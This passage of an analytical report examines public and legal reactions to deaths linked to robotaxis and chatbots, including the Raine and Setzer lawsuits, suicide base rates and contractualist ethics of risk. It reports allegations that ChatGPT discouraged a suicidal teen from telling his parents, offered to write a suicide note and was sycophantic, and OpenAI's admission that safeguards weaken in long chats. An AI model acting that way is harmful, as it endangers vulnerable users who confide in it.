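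At that rate, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about one time in seven by chance. The human rate is also a national average, which doesn't closely match the streets Waymo uses.

Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, shows roughly how much driving a firm answer requires. If human drivers have a fatal crash every 100 million miles on average, a fleet with the same rate would average 3 in 300 million miles, with about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Any death would increase the number of miles needed. Zipper cites a later estimate by Koopman of around 2 billion miles.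 At its spring 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take another eight years to reach that total, though its fleet is growing.

Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. It would still be surprising if cars with 95% fewer serious crashes killed people as often as human drivers do. But deaths could fall less than serious crashes. Zipper quotes Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, who suspects that fewer robotaxi passengers wear seat belts, which would make a given crash more deadly.

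Zipper also argues that convenient robotaxis will increase total driving, so deaths might not fall even if each trip is safer. This could happen with cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. At one-fifth of the human crash rate, however, injuries would rise only if robotaxis added more than four new miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### Tempe, San Francisco and Dallas

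On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Police released video from the car, and Arizona's governor called it "disturbing and alarming" and suspended Uber's tests in the state. Uber halted its tests elsewhere too and settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

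Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving division two years later. Public confidence fell soon after the crash. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018. A man using Tesla's Autopilot died five days after Herzberg, so her death may not account for the whole increase.

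The crash that did the most damage to a robotaxi company killed no one. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, the robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped, but its sensors failed to detect that she was pinned underneath. It then pulled over to the curb, dragging her 20 feet.

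Cruise left the dragging out of its early accounts to the press and regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company then stopped driverless service nationwide. Zipper reports that Cruise paid the woman about $10 million and that California regulators fined it for not being fully truthful. General Motors closed the business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. City officials had been complaining about robotaxis before the crash, and San Francisco's fire chief had recorded 55 cases that year in which they interfered with emergency crews.

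In August 2026, a man in Dallas stepped into the street outside a crosswalk, and an SUV going 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him. Brad Ideas' *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* says the impact threw him about 30 feet into the side of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed from 24 mph to 5. He died in the hospital. Police said nobody was at fault, and Waymo's cars were still on the road three months later. Waymo published its car's speed and how far away the car had detected him. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) contrasted this openness with Cruise's conduct.

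In these cases, people's responses didn't seem to depend on whether the victim was named. The press named Herzberg, but the woman in San Francisco remained anonymous and survived, and her case still became a scandal that took Cruise's cars off the road. The man in Dallas died, and little happened to Waymo. All three were identified people, whether or not the public learned their names. The cases differed more clearly in whether the car had made an avoidable mistake and whether the company had been honest about it. Three cases can't establish that these differences caused the outcomes, especially since Waymo had a much longer safety record than Uber or Cruise.

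Regulators also act when a victim has only minor injuries or when there is no victim. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind an SUV near a school. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. The child had minor injuries, and two federal agencies opened investigations. That November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining whether a software fix had kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, although Waymo had reported no collisions.

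News coverage is less discriminating. According to Waymo, a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart in July 2026 and then swerved into a Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's headline was *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Teoh and colleagues relied on this attention when they found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They assumed that none were missing because the media would have covered one. That assumption would not work for American road deaths in general, which exceed 40,000 a year.

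### How people judge a machine's mistakes

Psychologists have tried to measure how much safer than humans people want self-driving cars to be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. They compared the risk levels that the same share of people accepted from each type of vehicle. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than the current risk from traffic.

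An 82% reduction in injury crashes makes Waymo between five and six times as safe as human drivers by that measure, and a 95% reduction in serious crashes makes it about 20 times as safe. Both figures would meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three experiments, with 4,566 people in total, on the reasons for such demands. It identifies two biases. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a computer's decisions even when they are better than a person's. The other is the better-than-average effect, in which most people think they drive more safely than most others. Both proved hard to correct. Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies may be wrong to emphasize safety so much when promoting the cars, since drivers who already feel very safe have little reason to want a safer substitute.

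A second group of experiments concerns reactions to a crash that has already happened. In the five experiments of *Machines versus humans*, Liu, Du and Xu (2019) gave a total of 1,267 people short descriptions of crashes involving either a self-driving or a human-driven vehicle. People tended to rate the self-driving crashes as more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed, and even when the self-driving vehicle had not caused the crash. The researchers attribute this to negative feelings that people already had about self-driving vehicles.

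People sometimes blame the human driver more than the machine. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while either a human or a computer was driving and the other could intervene. When only one of them had made a mistake, people put more of the blame on that one. When both had, people reduced the computer's share. Both made mistakes in the Tempe crash, where the software failed to respond properly to Herzberg and the safety driver failed to watch the road. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no human driver to take the blame.

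People seem to judge self-driving cars and their makers more harshly than human drivers. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people took the difficulty of the situation into account but still blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 5,633 people on crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants held its maker more liable than they held a blameless human driver or the maker of that driver's car. They paid more attention to the automated car and then found it easier to think of things it could have done to avoid the crash. Templeton reasons similarly in an article on Dallas, considering Waymo blameless but still asking whether the car could have sped up and been gone before the man landed.

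### Other explanations for the reaction

These experiments changed the driver but kept the victim much the same. People judged the self-driving version more harshly even though the victim was equally identified in both, so identification cannot fully explain public anger about robotaxi deaths.

Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the public reaction to single crashes. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) found that people worry most about risks that seem new and poorly understood, or that inspire dread, including those they feel unable to control. He also noted that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm because people take it as a sign of worse to come. That inference may be reasonable for self-driving cars. Thousands of Waymos share similar software, so a crash in one may reveal a defect in the rest, whereas one human driver's mistake is weak evidence about other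 drivers. The public should learn less from each new crash as Waymo's record gets longer.

People also tolerate more risk when they have chosen it. Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones. Loss of control could make someone reluctant to ride in a robotaxi. It explains less of the anger over what happened to Herzberg or the woman in San Francisco, because a pedestrian doesn't control the car that hits her, whether a person or a computer is driving.

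The same is true of overconfidence. In a 1981 study by Svenson, 93% of the American participants rated themselves more skillful than the median driver in the group. Some people who think they are safer than average are right, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver could reasonably want a robotaxi to be safer than she is, not just safer than the average driver. But as a pedestrian she is exposed to drunk and distracted drivers too, and her own driving skill does not protect her from them.

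Passengers and bystanders can both feel betrayed by a self-driving car. In *Betrayal aversion*, Koehler and Gershoff (2003) studied reactions to safety products that cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. Participants chose between two air bags. With the first, they had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. The second cut this to 1% but added a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill them. Most people chose the first, nearly doubling their risk of death to avoid a tiny chance of betrayal. When the researchers replaced the extra risk with an equal one that involved no betrayal, most people chose the safer air bag. None of the possible victims was identified, so a community could reject a life-saving technology out of aversion to betrayal before it had harmed anyone.

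A company that advertises its cars as safer than human drivers may invite the same response. After Waymos passed stopped school buses in Austin, a police lieutenant told FOX 4 that this was "surprising for a system that's supposed to be significantly safer than humans" (*Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*). He added, "One incident is too many," a standard few police officers would apply to human drivers.

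None of these experiments varied identification alone, and it is hard to find a study of self-driving cars that has. A suitable one could tell every participant that robotaxis had reduced a city's road deaths from 10 a year to 2, and describe one of the 2 deaths. Only half of the participants would learn the victim's name, with every other detail the same. The researchers would then need to repeat the comparison with a human driver, to see whether a name matters more when a machine is responsible. Judging by the large replications of the donation experiments, the name alone might well have little effect. Telling some participants that the car had made an avoidable mistake, or that the company had hidden the mistake, seems more likely to have a larger effect.

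## How deaths linked to chatbots led to lawsuits and bills

Investigators can usually work out what a robotaxi did and whether it caused an injury, but it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot caused a suicide, even when a full record of the conversation survives. The two best-known cases are those of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, American teenagers whose parents sued the companies behind the chatbots their sons had confided in. Within two years of the first suit, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, nine had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and both chambers of Congress had taken up bills to protect children who use chatbots.

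### Two families' accounts

Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on a character that acted as his romantic partner, and that the company had recklessly offered minors lifelike companions without proper safeguards. Character.AI pointed to notices in its chats saying that the characters' words were made up. In court, it argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reports that a federal judge rejected that argument and let the suit proceed, without deciding whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

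In January 2026, before the case reached a trial on that question, Character.AI agreed to settle it and similar suits. A settlement sets no precedent, as the website AI Productivity points out.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents had not known that he was in a suicidal crisis. The Public's Radio reports in *Their teenage sons died by suicide* that his parents then looked through his phone and found long conversations in which he had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and plans. His father, Matthew Raine, says the chatbot discouraged Adam from seeking his parents' help and offered to write a suicide note. In his *Written Testimony* (2025) to the Senate, he said that ChatGPT had "spent months coaching him towards suicide."

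The Raines sued OpenAI that August. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. They also argued that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the conversations, since it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

OpenAI replied in November that Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its rules against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response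 "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault in everyone else (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*).

These accounts are less contradictory than they sound. A chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. It could also have contributed to a death even if the person had earlier suicidal thoughts, because a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

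Both sides rely on the same chat logs, but the public has seen only parts of them. OpenAI said the Raines had quoted selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), Matthew Raine said it would have been an outrage if his family had never learned what happened. He argued that no company should be able to use fine print to hide evidence of harm to children.

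### How the cases spread

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the post's acknowledgment that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI said ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but break its own rules many messages later. The company introduced parental controls a month later. Matthew Raine was unimpressed, and cited a *Washington Post* columnist who had got around them within minutes. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes later changes, including alerts to parents and to a contact chosen by the user. Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

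In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven chatbot providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Days later, a Senate subcommittee held what Lima-Strong (2025) describes in *Transcript* as lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. Three of the five witnesses were parents, including Garcia and Matthew Raine.

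More families sued that fall. By mid-November, lawyers were asking a California court to coordinate eight cases against OpenAI, five of them over deaths. Those who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The court coordinated 12 cases in February 2026, and by June more than 20 suits were pending against the company, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

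One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia," a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). If the family's account is right, OpenAI could not attribute his death to an earlier illness, as it does Adam's. But teenagers can hide a crisis, as the Raines discovered, and how often those words appeared doesn't show how the conversations affected him.

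State governments then brought their own cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight suits with the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The suits cover suicides as well as bad medical advice, bad tax advice and AI agents that committed computer crimes. A state that argues deception may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which would make its case easier to prove than the Raines'.

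### The bills

Legislators in more than 30 states introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. These figures come from *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. Most of the laws address emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten include provisions for minors. McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) that technology companies have helped write some of the rules while seeking exemptions for their main products. The article's photograph shows a mother among mementos of her daughter Juliana, who died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots at 13.

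The US House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117. The act combines more than a dozen bills, including one requiring safeguards for minors who use chatbots (Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026)). Its centerpiece is a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) that leaves out a duty of care, a legal obligation for social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. A week before the vote, Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of KOSA's sponsors, called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026)).

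On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which included the duty of care. The package would require AI companies to add privacy protections for children and offer "family accounts" that let parents manage their children's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor, but the two chambers would still have to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Their main dispute is over social media, since both packages contain safeguards for chatbots.

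### Was it an availability cascade?

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how a few vivid cases can lead to poor regulation. People judge a risk partly by how easily they can think of examples. One publicized case makes the next more newsworthy, and people who know little about the subject take other people's alarm as evidence. Those with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. The danger becomes more believable as more people talk about it, even if nobody has learned anything new. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call people who deliberately encourage it "availability entrepreneurs."

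One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State that developers had built beside buried chemical waste. Residents' fears attracted national news coverage in 1978 and helped bring about an expensive federal cleanup law. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents' health had never justified the scale of the response.

Parts of the chatbot story match this pattern. Four days after the Senate hearing, Jarvis (2025) wrote in *Chatbots Are Hurting Kids. Here's What We Can Do* that Adam's death and similar stories had "shaken us all awake." In February 2026, campaigners in Los Angeles displayed giant smartphones with pictures of 50 children who had died because of online harm (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, credits those suits with raising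 public awareness. Legislators acted on these cases when, according to JCOTS, there was little scientific evidence that chatbot design caused such harm across the population.

The focus on children also seems to result from publicity. Three of the five people in the first group of death cases were adults, and JCOTS found documented harm to adults as well as minors, yet the bills in Congress mainly protect minors. A White House order also contributed. It discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for that reason.

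Other parts of the story don't fit a pure cascade, in which people learn about a risk mainly from one another's reactions. Here, each stage produced some new evidence. The Raines published extracts from the logs, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Critics didn't keep quiet either. In the House, 117 members voted against the package, and companies lobbied openly. Congress has also been arguing about children's online safety for about five years, so chatbots became another target of an existing campaign against social media. The cascade theory seems to explain how quickly a few cases became familiar better than it explains what the laws contain. A cascade can begin with a real danger, so the theory can't show that the public is wrong to worry.

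### Stories, statistics and concern about AI

Tabi Ward, Michael Noetel and colleagues tested whether stories about victims make people more worried about AI than statistics do. They wrote short texts about several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, one text described an individual victim and another gave the scale of the problem in numbers. An AI model wrote the first drafts, and the researchers edited them to keep length and tone consistent. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read one text each, and measured their concern about AI before and after.

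Every text increased concern, but those about an individual victim increased it more, and the difference was statistically significant. With roughly 900 people reading each kind of text, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation would be significant, so this result alone does not show that the victim had a large effect.

Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. In a mediation analysis, which checks whether one measurement can account for the link between two others, vividness accounted for the extra concern. But the researchers did not vary vividness separately from the presence of a victim, so something else about the stories could have made them seem both more vivid and more worrying. The most persuasive story was about an imagined future victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, so readers apparently don't need a real victim to become more concerned.

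This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the large replications of the identified-victim effect, which measured giving rather than concern. Like the Rokia letters, Ward and colleagues' two versions differed in more than whether they identified someone. They recruited members of the public online and recorded only their immediate reactions. The experiment doesn't show that a legislator who hears a bereaved father will vote differently, or that the extra concern lasts a week.

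Surveys show that many Americans already favor regulation and company liability. JCOTS cites an Ipsos survey in which 60% wanted government rules to keep AI outputs from causing harm, and a Pew survey in which 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. DOAR (2026), a company that advises trial lawyers, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service. Two-thirds said chatbot companies should be responsible when their systems "play a role in a suicide," and more than three-quarters supported safeguards such as offering a hotline number or passing worrying conversations to a human reviewer. Older respondents were more likely to hold companies responsible, while those familiar with AI were less likely to.

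DOAR's finding concerns cases where a chatbot plays a role in a suicide, but OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT played a role in Adam's. A juror could agree that a company is responsible in such cases and still side with OpenAI on that point. These surveys also can't show how much of the public's concern came from the deaths, since people have other reasons to worry about AI, such as their jobs.

### How many users would die anyway?

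A very popular product will have many users who die by suicide, even if it has no effect on anyone's risk. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Among the approximately 22 million Americans aged 13 to 17, the rate is roughly 7 in 100,000. The Pew survey that JCOTS cites found that 64% of this age group use chatbots and 28% do so almost daily.

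| Group | People | Annual suicide rate | Expected deaths a year with no chatbot effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 800 million | 9 in 100,000 | 72,000 |
| American teenagers who use chatbots | 14 million | 7 in 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| American teenagers who use them almost daily | 6.2 million | 7 in 100,000 | About 430 |

On these figures, about 19 American teenagers who use chatbots would die by suicide in an average week even if chatbots caused none of these deaths. In a 2025 interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a similar calculation to estimate that 1,500 people worldwide who talked to ChatGPT were taking their own lives each week. The estimates assume that users are as likely to die by suicide as other people. The true numbers could be higher if people in distress are especially likely to confide in a chatbot, or lower if users tend to be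 better off.

So a teenager's use of a chatbot before his death is almost no evidence that the chatbot contributed to it, and the same is true of a list of such teenagers. JCOTS reports that *The New York Times* documented over 50 cases of psychological crisis linked to chatbots within a year, a tiny number compared with hundreds of millions of users. But journalists and lawyers find only some of the cases, so the small number doesn't show that chatbots are safe.

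By the same calculation, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year. An effect of that size could go unnoticed, because national suicide rates often change by several percent from one year to the next for other reasons. Twenty lawsuits, or even 200, would be compatible with either an increase or a decrease.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people a week. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, since more than 1% of adults in the United States make a suicide plan each year, and some of them would naturally mention it to a chatbot. But the chatbot's replies matter a great deal at this scale, because a dangerous answer to 1% of these people would reach 12,000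 users a week.

### Evidence of help and harm

Some people say a chatbot saved them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% of whom said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and could only reach people who were alive and still using the app. Its bias is therefore the opposite of that in the lawsuits, which concern only users who came to harm.

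Randomized trials avoid this problem but have covered narrower questions. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot researchers built for therapy, Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to use it or join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among those who used it. But the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when a teenager talks to a general-purpose chatbot alone.

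Fang and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who chose to use ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. This finding was a correlation, so lonelier people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

None of these studies measured deaths. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% change in a suicide rate of 9 in 100,000, a trial would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year. A company with 800 million users might be able to compare versions of its product on that scale, but it would be hard to justify giving half the participants a version it believed to be more dangerous.

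### Moral panic or defective product?

The lack of evidence about overall effects is one reason to be wary of the new laws. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns legislators against a moral panic. The report was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies. Ambrose argues that every new technology sets off an impulse to "protect the children," and that legislators are now copying ineffective social media policies such as age checks and outright bans. She says these would inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools.

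Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and other events show "a clear need" for effective rules, and she recommends some for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts. She disagrees more sharply with the families about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. She tells policymakers not to make it a scapegoat, while the plaintiffs treat it as a central defect. According to AI Productivity, they claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic."

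The families respond to the statistics by saying that their cases don't depend on averages. They argue that the logs contain replies no safe product would give and that OpenAI could have prevented them, not that ChatGPT must be dangerous because Adam used it and then died. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the Raines argue that a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A product can fail that test even if most of its users benefit.

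In the hypothetical city of a million, the chatbot prevented 8 deaths a year overall, but an average would hide the tenfold increase in risk for 10,000 vulnerable users. If engineers could correct the dangerous replies and return those users' risk to its original level without making the chatbot less useful to anyone else, expected deaths would fall from 2 to about 1.1 a year. The families' argument is about whether OpenAI should have made that correction, and the 8 prevented deaths don't affect that question. They would matter if the only remedy were to ban the chatbot, or if the correction made it much less helpful to other people in distress.

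The logs are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but much weaker evidence of what Adam would have done without it. OpenAI's admission about long conversations makes it less likely that his were a freak event, but the logs can't show how common such failures were, because the conversations that reach a court are those that ended badly. Proof of a defect in GPT-4o would not establish that the models that have since replaced it share the problem.

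Researchers could investigate the defect without waiting for more deaths. They could simulate thousands of long conversations with users in crisis, count the dangerous replies, and repeat the test on each new model. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of this kind. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, and recommends that states require companies to disclose enough for outsiders to check their claims.

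## Judging a risk before anyone is harmed: ex ante fairness

The families suing OpenAI argue that the good ChatGPT does for other users can't excuse what it wrote to their children. Contractualism, a theory in moral philosophy, supports such arguments. It holds that an act is wrong if nobody could justify the principle behind it to each person affected. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Contractualists disagree about products that will almost certainly harm someone, but nobody can say whom in advance. Some judge such a product ex ante, by the chances each person faces before anyone is hurt. Robotaxis do well by that standard, while the verdict on chatbots depends on how much is known about their users.

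### Comparing complaints without adding them up

A complaint is one person's objection to an act or principle, measured by how much it burdens her. Contractualists compare the strongest complaint against each option and look for the option where that complaint is weakest. Endörfer explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) that this approach is based on two rules. The individualist restriction allows only objections that a single person could make on her own behalf. Under the greater burden principle, nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

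Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's best-known example. A worker in a television transmitter room is suffering very painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will annoy millions of viewers. A utilitarian adds up the annoyance, and with enough viewers it outweighs the worker's pain. A contractualist rejects this adding up, which philosophers call aggregation, and compares the worker with one viewer at a time. His pain is worse than any single viewer's annoyance, so he should be freed. The usual defense of this approach is that people are separate. C. S. Lewis pointed out that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room is in twice as much pain.

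That works when everyone knows who will suffer what. But as the legal scholar Barbara Fried has observed, even someone who fires a gun at another person's head can't be certain of hurting him. Contractualists therefore need a way to measure complaints about risk. Under the ex ante rule, the strength of a person's complaint is the harm multiplied by its probability for that person, so a 1% risk of death counts a hundredth as much as certain death.

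### Three vaccines and a trapped miner

Johann Frick worked out this version of contractualism in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes Frick's main cases and assigns numbers to their outcomes. In one case, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, life with a paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0.

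| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths | Expected score for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyzing | Every child survives with one paralyzed leg | 0 | 8 |
| Risky | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| Selective | Fails in 1,000 known children because of their genes and protects the rest fully | 1,000 | 0 for the 1,000, 10 for the rest |

A guardian who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose the risky vaccine for her over the paralyzing one. Every other child faces the same odds, so a million such guardians would all agree. If Ann then died, the official in charge could truthfully tell her parents that the choice had been the best one for her, given what anyone knew. Frick's argument generalizes to what economists call ex ante Pareto, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any alternative.

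The selective vaccine is expected to kill exactly as many children as the risky one, yet the rule ranks it last. If it were chosen over the risky vaccine, each doomed child would lose 9.99 points and each of the others would gain a hundredth of a point. Frick says we know that someone will die with either vaccine, but we know who only with the selective one.

This explains why the rule permits many useful risks. Road building, air travel and most medicines kill a few people, and contractualism would be useless for guiding policy if each of those deaths gave someone a veto. But the rule is very permissive. If the children would mind a paralyzed leg only slightly, scoring life with one at 9.9, the rule would still favor the risky vaccine and its thousand deaths.

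Frick's other case is a mining accident much like the one Stefánsson uses. Jones will die in a mineshaft without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of the 100 other people who work in the mine. The safety work would save two lives on average and the rescue only one. But Jones can complain of certain death, while each of the other miners can complain only of missing a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. Since the rule doesn't allow adding up the miners' complaints, it favors rescuing Jones.

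The same comparison holds with 1,000 other miners, when the rescue leads to twenty expected deaths, or with a million, when it leads to 20,000. Frick concedes that this goes too far. He therefore treats the contractualist verdict as one moral reason among several, which a large enough loss of life can outweigh.

Jones's advantage comes from the size of his risk. Someone whose name and face everyone knew, but who faced only a 1% chance of death, would have a weaker claim than an anonymous miner facing 3%. Rüger therefore objects to Frick's describing the argument as a defense of identified lives in general. (Whether concentrated risk deserves priority for some other reason is a separate question.)

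### Robotaxis, chatbots and the million residents

In the hypothetical city, replacing human drivers with robotaxis cuts every resident's annual risk of dying in traffic from 10 in a million to 2 in a million. No resident has an ex ante complaint against the switch, but each has one against refusing it, equal to an 8-in-a-million chance of death. The city should therefore switch, even though its officials know that a robotaxi will probably kill someone within the year.

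The rule can also permit a switch that makes some residents less safe. If robotaxis were bad at recognizing wheelchairs and raised wheelchair users' risk from 10 to 12 in a million, their complaint would be 2 in a million. That is weaker than the complaint everyone else would have if the city kept its human drivers.

A theory that favors the trapped miner does not support residents who vote to bring back human drivers after a robotaxi kills a named child. While the child is in an ambulance, she is in Jones's position, and the city should go to great expense to save her. After her death, banning robotaxis can't help her, and it would raise every surviving resident's risk by 8 in a million. The vote would need some other justification, such as evidence from the crash that the cars are more dangerous than anyone had thought.

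The chatbot prevents just as many deaths, but it lowers the risk for 990,000 residents by about 9 in a million and raises it for the 10,000 vulnerable users by 90 in a million. If the only options are to allow the chatbot or ban it, the vulnerable users' complaint is ten times as strong as anyone else's. Under the rule, a ban is therefore the better option, even though it would lead to 8 more expected deaths a year. The rule would allow the chatbot only if the vulnerable users' risk rose to no more than about 19 in a million.

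A third option, having engineers correct the dangerous replies, changes this. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. The vulnerable users could therefore demand the correction, provided that the chatbot stayed as useful to everyone else. This gives a contractualist basis for the families' argument that OpenAI should have made such a correction.

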